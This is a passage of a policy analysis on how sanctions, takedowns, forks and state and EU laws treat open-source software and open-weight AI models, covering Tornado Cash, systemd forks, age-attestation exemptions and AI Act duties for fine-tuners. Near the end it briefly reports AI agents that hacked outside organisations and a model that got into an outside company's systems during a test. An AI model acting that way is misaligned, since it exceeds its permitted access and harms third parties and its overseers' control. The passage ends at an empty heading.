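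*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) followed activity on three blockchains until June 2025. Use of Tornado Cash fell within weeks of the sanctions, and few new addresses appeared after that, even once the sanctions were lifted. Addresses are an imperfect measure, since one person can have many, and Tornado Cash's users have more reason than most to open new ones. The earlier study examined 487 addresses for deposits after the sanctions, and only 75 of them had deposited before. Some of the other 412 may have belonged to newcomers, but many could equally have belonged to old users who did not want to be recognised.

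Six users, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, challenged the sanctions in court and won on 26 November 2024 in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreign "property", and the judges held that immutable smart contracts are not property because nobody can own them, control them or stop others from using them. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also does business without a person operating it. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the appeal judges rejected this comparison because a vending machine has an owner.

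This ruling did not cover contracts that somebody can still change, and the judges declined to decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The Treasury did not appeal further. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and told the trial court that the dispute was over. In April, the plaintiffs won the judgment they had sought to stop the Treasury from reversing the delisting. The delisting did not extend to Roman Semenov, one of the developers, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

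Prosecutors had more success against the developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering, which he appealed. The United States charged Roman Storm and Semenov, who was still at large. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors could try those again. American prosecutors focused much more on how the developers ran and profited from the service, including its website, than on their publication of code.

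### The fork of systemd

The systemd forks were a response to an added feature, not a removal order. In March 2026, systemd's developers accepted an optional birth-date field. Three days later Jeffrey Sardina, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, published Liberated systemd, a copy without the field. By April it had 719 stars (GitHub bookmarks), according to Ageless Linux's *Liberated systemd* (2026), a sympathetic account. At least ten other protest forks had appeared, most with a single change and no further work. The owner of one unofficial copy stopped updating it just before the field was added and hoped that more capable developers would do the same.

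Sardina kept Liberated systemd going, although it too had looked unlikely to last. It's FOSS's *Someone Forked systemd to Strip Out Its Age Verification Support* found it 37 changes behind the official version soon after its launch, and FAUN.dev's *Systemd Gets a birthDate Field* called it unsuitable for serious use. Sardina merged the official changes at least weekly and ran systemd's own tests before publishing. The first formal release came out in June, shortly after the official version with the same number.

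Borisov reports in *Someone Forked systemd Over Its New Birth Date Field* that the fork comes with no promise of its own bug fixes or security patches. It inherits the official ones, but users have to wait for Sardina to merge them. In April, someone who had installed the fork on Arch Linux reported an error that did not occur with the official version. The volunteer who packages the fork suspected that it did not yet include a fix, according to the Arch User Repository's *systemd-liberated-git* (2026), which listed 15 votes for the package.

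No major distribution had adopted the fork by the spring. OpenMandriva did not consider the field a concern. Garuda, despite its statement against age checks, regarded the field as inert and kept the official version. Arch users can get rid of the field without a fork, since another Arch package, *systemd-remove-birthdate*, removes it from the official stable releases.

The one-year test cannot be applied to Liberated systemd until March 2027. So far it has received fixes and found some users, but it has depended on one maintainer. It also depends on systemd, the project its maintainer objects to. Removing the field is easy for now because very little else uses it. If systemd's developers built other features on the field, Sardina would have to rewrite more code with each release.

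Dylan Taylor, who wrote the original change, received death threats after opponents published Taylor's personal information. Taylor closed the public discussion pages on all of his or her projects, then suggested putting the age question in Calamares, an installer many distributions share, and letting each distribution turn it on or off. A distribution that disliked the laws could then leave the question off without maintaining a fork.

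### How long forks last

Very few copies ("forks") of a project become independent projects. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) searched 47 million GitHub forks for "hard forks", their term for forks that develop independently, and found 15,306, or about one in 3,000. The vast majority of all forks showed no activity after being created.

Even among the hard forks, 43.6% eventually became inactive. Another 47.6% outlived the original, and both projects stayed active for a long time in only 8.8% of cases. These forks were already unusually successful, because the researchers excluded any with fewer than three stars or no changes of its own. They separately examined 1,052 hard forks of projects that were already inactive, which is closer to what happens after a removal order. About 60% of these forks stayed active for more than six months,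 though that is a less demanding threshold than a year.

Robles and González-Barahona reported more encouraging results. Of the 220 forks in their sample, 13.8% had died while the original survived, and in another 8.7% of cases both had died. But they found the forks through Wikipedia, which seldom has articles about projects that collapsed after a month. They attributed 24 of the forks to legal reasons, a category that combines licence and trademark disputes with changes made to comply with laws, so their figures are weak evidence about removal orders.

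Struggling projects survive more often because new people take over the original than because someone continues a fork. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects and found that core developers had abandoned 315 of them. New core developers rescued 128 of those, or 41%. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) found that people rarely use forks to continue a failed project, even though the failed projects it examined had a median of 400 forks.

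A removal order makes it harder for others to continue a program. Someone who takes over an abandoned project inherits its name, website, users and list of known bugs. But Nintendo took Yuzu's web address and GitHub removed the copies, so the successors had to start again elsewhere under another name. This seldom works even when nobody is trying to stop it. Losing the original developers may matter less. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), a study of forks after licence changes, cites research showing that hard forks are usually run by different people who have little contact with the original team.

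### What an order can stop

Copies survive mostly because making one is free and requires no coordination. Some survive by accident. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined malicious packages for the programming language Go, which nobody was trying to preserve. In June, 74 of the repositories in its sample were gone from GitHub, but a month later a download service run by Google was still supplying code from them. AI models are at least as hard to eradicate, because people re-upload them deliberately.

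To continue a project from a copy, volunteers need to know which version is current and where to report problems, and some of them have to understand the code well enough to change it. A large project may also need money. A court can order a host to close an account, and it can fine or imprison a developer it can identify. Yuzu lost its developers, website and income all at once through its settlement with Nintendo, while the RIAA's notice removed youtube-dl only from its main host, for 24 days.

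VideoLAN doesn't fit this explanation well. It has a French address and a well-known president, yet it has published libdvdcss for a quarter of a century. A project that is easy to find can evidently continue if the local law is favourable or nobody wants to sue. Eden's developers mostly used pseudonyms and ran their own server, and they also kept working. Their arrangement is more fragile, because a server has to be somewhere and someone has to pay for it.

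Tornado Cash's contracts run without a maintainer, so arresting the developers could not shut them down, but most users still left. This was partly because a mixer hides people better when more people use it, so each departure makes it less useful to those who stay. A video downloader, by contrast, works equally well however many people use it. Sanctions also threatened the users themselves, whereas the RIAA and Nintendo went after developers and hosts.

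A copy's usefulness also depends on how quickly the program goes out of date. The encryption on DVDs has not changed since the 1990s, so a very old copy of libdvdcss still plays most discs. youtube-dl can stop working within weeks when a video site changes its pages, so a mirror of it soon becomes useless. The final version of Yuzu still runs most of the games it ran in March 2024, but newer games may need changes that only a maintained fork would make. That is presumably why Nintendo pursued the 8,500 copies on GitHub after it had already stopped Yuzu's developers. It is less obvious whether an AI model's weights need such upkeep.

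## Exemptions for open source and how they are worded

Volunteer projects can also try to persuade lawmakers to exempt them from a mandate. In 2026 this worked in Colorado and then in California. Linux developers spent the spring arguing over whether to add an age question for California, and by September the state had dropped that requirement for nearly all of them.

### Who speaks for a project with no head

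Most volunteer projects have nobody who can lobby for changes to a law or promise that the project will comply with a compromise, as a company's lobbyist can. Debian is better organised than most because its developers can vote on a common position, but voting takes time. In December 2023 they voted on a statement about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law, and finished about three weeks after negotiators had agreed on the text.

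Other organisations therefore speak for the projects, mostly on their own initiative. In the age-signal debate, these included the computer maker System76, Red Hat, the digital rights group EFF and several other non-profits. The Open Source Initiative, the FreeBSD Foundation and two other bodies warned in a joint statement in late May that 98% of codebases contain open-source code.

Companies had the most direct reason to lobby. FOSS Force (2026) argued that states would take action against visible sellers and ignore people who install Fedora at home. System76 sells computers from Denver, so it would be an easy defendant in Colorado.

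These groups can explain how the software works, suggest wording and drop their own opposition, but they can't promise that volunteers will obey a law. They can also argue that the law is aimed at somebody else. GitHub's *Why age assurance laws matter for developers* does this by describing the risks that young people face in open-source communities as materially different. Their help gives lawmakers a bill that is easier to defend and has fewer opponents.

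Projects that had threatened to leave also helped the lobbyists. EFF's opposition letter of 11 May, *A.B. 1856* (2026), told California's lawmakers that one project had blocked all Californian users because it had no feasible way to comply. The project was apparently MidnightBSD, and the claim was exaggerated. MidnightBSD had changed its licence to bar Californians only from desktop use, and by then it had also proposed its own age service.

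### Colorado goes first

Colorado's bill, SB26-051, followed California's law closely. Senator Matt Ball and colleagues introduced it in January 2026, and the Senate passed it on 3 March by 28 votes to 7, with no exemption for open source. Carl Richell, System76's founder and chief executive, met Ball six days later. Richell wrote in a post that Ball had suggested excluding open-source software. GamingOnLinux's *System76 fighting for open source being excluded from Colorado age checks* (2026) reproduces the post.

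Bonifield says the sponsors then invited people from the local open-source community to propose changes. According to Richell in System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation*, his staff, Red Hat and other volunteers looked for weaknesses in the drafts, exchanged many versions with legislators and argued against their own wording, because they expected to have to defend it at hearings.

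Richell testified before a House committee on 23 April. Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026) records that the committee adopted three amendments without objection and then advanced the bill by 7 votes to 6. With such a thin margin, the sponsors had good reason not to antagonize Linux users, though it is hard to say whether the exemption changed any votes. The legislature finished work on the bill on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 3 June. Its duties begin on 1 July 2028.

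### California follows

Richell wanted to set an example in Colorado that California could copy, and he exchanged wording with lobbyists there. He wrote that he was "a bit in shock" but that it had worked.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote California's AB 1043, introduced AB 1856 in February. In April, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill responded to Governor Newsom's request for changes to suit streaming services and video game developers, and that Wicks also wanted to extend the age signals to websites. The version before the committee exempted systems with no account setup but had no exemption for open source. Some news reports instead say the bill was introduced to help Linux.

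An amendment published on 18 May added the exemption, according to Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules* (2026). That was a week after EFF's letter and 17 days after Colorado's legislature passed its version. The non-profits' joint statement came after the amendment, so it may have helped keep the exemption but cannot have prompted it.

The Assembly passed the bill 68–1 on 28 May. A Senate committee then removed the new duties for browsers and websites, and EFF withdrew its opposition. EFF told the Senate in a letter that this change and the open-source exemption resolved its main objections (Alajaji, 2026, *A.B. 1856*). The Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 69–0 the next day (CyberInsider, 2026).

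Newsom signed AB 1856 on 10 September, and CalMatters (2026) lists it as chapter 184 of the state's 2026 statutes. Ordinary Californian bills take effect on the following 1 January, the day AB 1043's duties begin, so exempt projects will not be subject to those duties even briefly.

Arch Linux and the other projects that put off a decision turned out to have chosen well. Dylan Taylor's birth-date field in systemd has lost most of its purpose in California, and MidnightBSD no longer needs its ban on Californians because the duty it was avoiding no longer applies to it.

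### The two wordings

Both exemptions depend on the licence. California's covers anyone who supplies an operating system or an app under a licence that lets users "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* uses the same words but adds that the provider or developer must not impose any "technical or contractual restrictions" on installing modified versions. It's FOSS's *Linux is Getting a Free Pass on Age Verification* explains that this condition is aimed at tivoization, which is named after TiVo's video recorders. They ran Linux but would not run a version the owner had changed.

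Colorado's exemption applies to the whole act and covers both operating system providers and app developers. California's is part of the definition of "operating system provider", so it does not clearly cover someone who only writes apps. EFF pointed this out in May and suggested a clarification, but the final text has the same structure. California did narrow its definition of an application to exclude components that are not offered to consumers as stand-alone programs. According to CyberInsider, this could exclude the libraries that Linux package managers install.

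Colorado's law also covers less, even before any exemptions apply. Its duties fall on operating system providers that run or preinstall an app store, and a store counts only if it distributes apps "on a commercial basis". Code repositories do not count. California has no commercial test, so any public website that distributes other people's applications is a "covered application store". Read literally, this definition includes Debian's package archive. A store must ask the user's operating system provider for an age signal, but Debian would no longer be a provider under the law, so the duty seems to have no effect there. California could have avoided this problem by adopting more of Colorado's wording.

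*California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (Novaknown, 2026) describes a larger loophole. California exempts the "person or entity" that distributes qualifying software, and an open-source application qualifies. Microsoft publishes several, so it could try to argue that it is not an operating system provider even for Windows. Colorado's wording has the same flaw. A court would probably reject the argument, because the law would then regulate almost nobody. Microsoft does not seem to be relying on it either. *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced an age interface for Windows two days before Newsom signed the bill.

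### Which systems pass

Neither law applies to AI models, but legislators copy each other's wording, so the table also shows how the same tests would apply to model weights if an AI law used them.

| | California's wording | Colorado's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Exempt as an operating system | Exempt, and outside the law anyway |
| SteamOS | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open-source phone system, locked bootloader | Exempt | Not exempt |
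| Weights under Apache 2.0 | Would pass | Would pass |
| Weights under a licence with use restrictions | Would probably pass | Depends on the restriction |

Debian's licences grant all the permissions the two states require. But since 2023 its installer has included some proprietary firmware (code that runs inside parts such as Wi-Fi cards), and firmware licences often forbid changes. A court would probably not treat the whole system as proprietary for that reason. Colorado's law would not apply to Debian even without the exemption, because Debian has no commercial app store.

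SteamOS, the operating system on Valve's Steam Deck handheld games console, is based on Arch Linux but includes Steam, Valve's proprietary store and game launcher. If a court considered the whole product, it would not qualify for the exemption in either California or Colorado, because Steam's licence doesn't let users modify the program, but the open-source parts would qualify if considered separately. SteamOS would meet Colorado's extra condition, since Valve lets owners install a different system. Even if SteamOS were exempt, Valve would still have an app store's duties in California.

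Suppose a company sells a phone with an entirely open-source operating system and a locked bootloader, which starts only versions of the system that the manufacturer has approved. Buyers may legally change the code but cannot run the changed version on their phone. California exempts the company anyway, because its test covers only the licence. Colorado does not, so the company would have to supply age signals there if the phone came with a commercial app store. Most Android phones fail both tests because they include Google's proprietary apps.

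Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss would pass both tests, because the Apache 2.0 licence they use lets anyone copy, modify (including by fine-tuning) and redistribute the weights. Their developers are very large companies, but neither state's exemption depends on how much money the distributor has.

Meta's Llama licence also allows copying, changing and sharing, but forbids certain uses. California's wording does not mention use, so Llama would probably qualify for the exemption, although its licence does not meet the Open Source Definition. Colorado's condition is stricter because the user must be free to install "all modified versions". A licence that forbade people to remove a model's safeguards would not qualify, because users could not install versions without them. A licence that banned military use might qualify, because anyone could still install any version. The EU's AI Act also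 has an open-source exemption, with its own conditions.

### Objections to the exemptions

Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told The Verge that exemptions "do not address the fundamental problem", because there are more effective and less invasive ways to protect children. EFF still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional. The law requires only a stated age, but EFF expects companies to check documents or faces to avoid fines.

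The exemption may make the rest of the law harder to overturn. Hirschman argued that people are less likely to push for change when they can easily leave, and an exemption is a kind of exit. Volunteers who faced ruinous fines were sympathetic opponents of the law, and most of them now have much less reason to fight it, although the exemption does nothing for people who use Windows or an iPhone.

Holwerda fears that the exempt systems will suffer as well. Developers worried about liability may refuse to let their apps and games run on a system that sends no age signal, which would push people back to Windows and macOS. But Artyom Zorin told The Verge that tighter rules on mainstream systems would probably raise Linux use to record levels, though his company makes Zorin OS and has something to gain from saying so. Neither prediction can be tested before the duties begin, but Holwerda's seems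 more plausible for large commercial services, which have lawyers and few Linux customers.

If Zorin is right, child-safety advocates have more to worry about. When a child installs an exempt system, apps get no signal and can go on presuming that the user is an adult. The Assembly committee took this kind of gap seriously in April, when it rejected film studios' request to let developers avoid the law by declaring their apps closed to minors. The committee thought that far too many developers would do so.

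The gap is probably small for desktop Linux, because few children install their own operating system and those who do could easily enter a false age. Locked phones and tablets are more worrying. A manufacturer could sell Californian families cheap open-source tablets that have no age signal and no way for the buyer to add one. Colorado's extra condition largely prevents this.

### Brazil's steering committee asks for a distinction

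Brazil's law also covers operating systems, but there the request for different treatment went to the regulator, the data protection agency ANPD. CGI.br, the country's internet steering committee, argued in its public note that an operating system basically lets someone run a machine, whereas a platform combines many services and manages its users' data in other ways. It asked ANPD to adjust the duties to each provider's risk and capacity, and to distinguish more explicitly between free and proprietary systems.

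The note says that the committee met on 18 June 2025. The year must be a mistake for 2026, because the note discusses how ANPD was implementing a law that the president did not sign until September 2025.

CGI.br praised ANPD for being open to public debate. ANPD had responded to the wider uncertainty mainly by consulting on advisory guidance. Such guidance could clarify what counts as a proportionate measure for a volunteer distribution. Unlike the American exemptions, it could not remove free systems from the law, and ANPD could later revise it.

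### The Cyber Resilience Act and its stewards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. It groups people who work on open-source software by what they do with it.

Manufacturers who sell a product have the full set of duties, including for the open-source components inside it. A company that builds curl into a router must check that curl does not make the router insecure, and must report any flaw it finds in curl to the project's maintainers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

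An "open-source software steward" is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The authorities cannot fine a steward. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act.

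The act became law in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including those in the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

Open-source groups had to lobby for this arrangement. The European Commission's proposal of September 2022 exempted open-source software only outside "commercial activity", and its preamble counted paid technical support as commercial. The Python Software Foundation feared liability for products that other people built with Python. In April 2023 about a dozen organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, complained in an open letter that lawmakers had not properly consulted them. The text that negotiators agreed on that November included the steward category. Unlike the lobbyists in Colorado and California, the foundations had to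 accept some duties.

Some projects are still hard to classify. Charging more than cost for technical support can count as commercial activity, and Daniel Stenberg's employer sells support for curl. Debian cannot be a steward because it is not a legal person.

### Money and control

Under the EU's approach, somebody remains responsible for the copy of curl in a router, whereas the American exemptions remove the duty without giving it to anyone else. If Dell sells a laptop with Ubuntu in California, it can probably claim the exemption because it distributes Ubuntu under open-source licences, even though it controls what is on the disk and earns money from the sale. EFF considered the law unclear on such commercial products.

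All three laws still tend to put the duty on whoever makes money from the software or controls what users can do with it. The encryption rule of January 2000 was similar, exempting public source code only if nobody owed royalties on products made from it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the duty depends mainly on who sells the product. In Colorado, it depends on whether there is a commercial app store and whether users can install their own versions. In California, it depends only on the licence, which is a poor guide to whether a provider makes money. The licence does roughly indicate control, because a provider cannot make people keep an age question that they are free to delete.

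System76 benefits from this. It sells computers with its own distribution, Pop!_OS, preinstalled, so AB 1043 had clearly covered it. Richell ends his account of the negotiations by announcing that Pop!_OS will not include age attestation.

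## Who is legally a distributor or fine-tuner of an open-weight model

In California and Colorado, whether an operating system is exempt depends mainly on its licence. The European Union's AI Act also exempts all but the most powerful open-source models from some duties. American state laws on advanced AI apply according to computing power and revenue, regardless of the licence. Nearly all these rules apply to whoever trained the model. Those who host it, fine-tune it as a hobby or upload another copy have far lighter duties, and sometimes none.

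The word "distributor" is misleading here because the AI Act gives distributors duties only for AI systems, which are working applications such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Someone who passes on bare weights is distributing a model, and for models the Act regulates only the "provider".

### The developer as provider

The Act's rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, so it would have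 needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations. Few developers train such a small model on that much text. These rules therefore probably don't apply to much of what people download from Hugging Face.

A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider need not be in Europe or charge money. The European Commission (2025) treats a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository as the provider.

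A model is on the market, however, only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives weights away to attract customers is clearly acting commercially. A student who trains a model for fun and uploads it may not be, and would then have no provider's duties. People argued for years over the same phrase in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act doesn't define it any more precisely for volunteers.

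| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source release | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
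| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that outsiders can already learn a good deal about a model from an open release, so less paperwork is necessary. But the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering both remain.

Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so it doesn't get the extra time.

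### Which releases count as open source, and for how long

The AI Act's test is stricter than California's. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Meta's Llama licence fails because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the guidelines specifically rule out conditions based on the number of users. Models without a licence also fail because nobody has permission to copy them.

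A developer can forbid some dangerous uses and keep the exemption, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. It can also sell optional support. It loses the exemption if it charges for access, shows advertisements on the only site that hosts the model, or collects users' personal data for anything except security.

The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a model with 70 billion parameters would reach after about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that the Commission is reviewing the threshold.

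The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from its training, but it can't argue that safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission treats safeguards as managing a risk that still exists, which is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

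Some of the other duties suit open-weight models poorly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must protect a model with systemic risk against theft, which is pointless once they have published it. They must also keep assessing and reducing its risks for as long as people use it, although they can't change the copies that others hold. The Commission can also order a recall. For a published model, the developer would have to delete its own listing and ask hubs to delete theirs. These duties are most useful before release, when the developer can still test the model or decide to keep it closed.

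### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence, beginning with requests for documents. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to talk informally with a company's technical staff before using these powers.

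The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission chose companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release.

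Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies. Some may well be open-weight developers, because copyright and training data are the two subjects on which an open-source release gives no exemption. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes her promising to take every step needed to make companies comply.

The next questions were about closed models. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information in late November, while campaigners urged it to move on to evaluations, fines and removals.

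The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to supervise a few dozen large developers, but it would be far too few for the makers of 170,000 Qwen derivatives, which is one practical reason to leave most fine-tuners alone.

Foreign developers are even harder to supervise. The Brussels think tank CEPS notes in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, yet anyone could download the weights. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. Foreign developers of smaller open-source models don't have to, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about those models.

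### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Fine-tuning can produce a new model under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner, or "downstream modifier", becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

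Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the fine-tuner's threshold is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical notes. By the same formula, this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. The hospital would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

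Developers often don't publish how much compute they used. A fine-tuner who can't find or estimate this figure should use a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff. That cutoff is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. In the example, this would lower the cutoff by a factor of about 60, and the hospital's compute would still be about 800 times below it.

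A fine-tuner whose modification meets the criterion has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the fine-tuner takes on the full set of duties and has to notify the Commission. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the criterion now. It expects more to do so as people use more compute to modify models, and says it may change its approach.

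Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by an American law firm, points out that the guidelines don't say whether repeated small modifications add up toward the threshold. This hardly matters for hobbyists, since someone who repeated the hospital's fine-tune every day would take 137 years to reach it, but it could affect a company that trains the same model heavily every few months.

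More seriously, compute is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, and the makers of some "abliterated" copies edit the weights directly without any training. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that stripping the safeguards from a powerful model changes its systemic risk enough to make the editor a provider. But its own FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

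Merging is another difficult case. Hobbyists combine the weights of several models into one, which takes minutes and no training. Under the guidelines, the compute behind all the merged weights counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. Two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations each total 1.26 × 10²⁵, so merging them would produce a model above the threshold even though neither original is. Most people merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and the shared training would presumably count only once. It is also unclear from the guidelines whether the person who merges two models has "used" the compute that went into them.

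Below the threshold, it is unclear who should document a modified model. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, unless the fine-tuner releases the model under its own name. But fine-tuners have no duty to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation clauses into their contracts. This could work between two companies, but an open-source developer that tried it would risk losing the exemption, because the licence must let people modify the model freely. The developer would also have to keep track of people it does not know.

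### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 16 times the training compute in the 70-billion-parameter example. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

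SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not weights that are already public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses much the same thresholds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is similar, but from 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

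Meta and Alibaba are well above the revenue threshold, so either would count as a large developer if it trained an open model on this scale. A start-up below the threshold would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model. A state might have trouble collecting a fine from a Chinese developer, much as California might have trouble enforcing its law against a volunteer in Austria.

These laws hardly affect fine-tuners. Under SB 53, the compute for fine-tuning counts toward the total, but a frontier developer must have used 10²⁶ operations itself. The hospital in the example falls short by a factor of more than two million, and someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards also falls short. The European guidelines mention changes in systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that they cover such a person, while the American laws depend only on who did the training.

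### The federal position

The United States requires no federal licence for AI models, open or closed. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary programme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. According to ComplexDiscovery, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

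MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme "apparently excludes open weight models". The administration has published little about the programme, so this account may be incomplete. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta had planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of a closed model that had got into an outside company's systems during a test. It seems odd to test a model less carefully when more people will be able to modify it.

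The exclusion followed a lobbying campaign. On 24 July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia published an industry letter in which 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Within days, the letter had 77 signatories. OpenAI and Google signed after the first version appeared, but Anthropic and Amazon did not. Many signatories had money at stake. For example, Nvidia sells chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Meta publishes open weights.

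Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Anthropic sells closed models and says a Chinese rival distilled one of them, so it has an interest in the outcome too.

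The more serious threats concerned Chinese models. On 22 July, a White House official accused Moonshot AI, the company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. A Moonshot executive had already denied such accusations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that possible responses included sanctions and adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The same day, a coalition of nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, on which many small American companies rely. At the end of July, the administration had not carried out any of these threats.

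ComplexDiscovery explains that sanctions and the Entity List would affect different people. Sanctions could stop Americans from dealing with a Chinese developer, whereas the Entity List mainly restricts what they may send to it. An American who has already downloaded Kimi K3 and wants to fine-tune it would probably face little risk from the Entity List. Sanctions would be a greater concern for an American hub that hosts the developer's account, as they were for GitHub in the Tornado Cash case.

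### What hubs must remove

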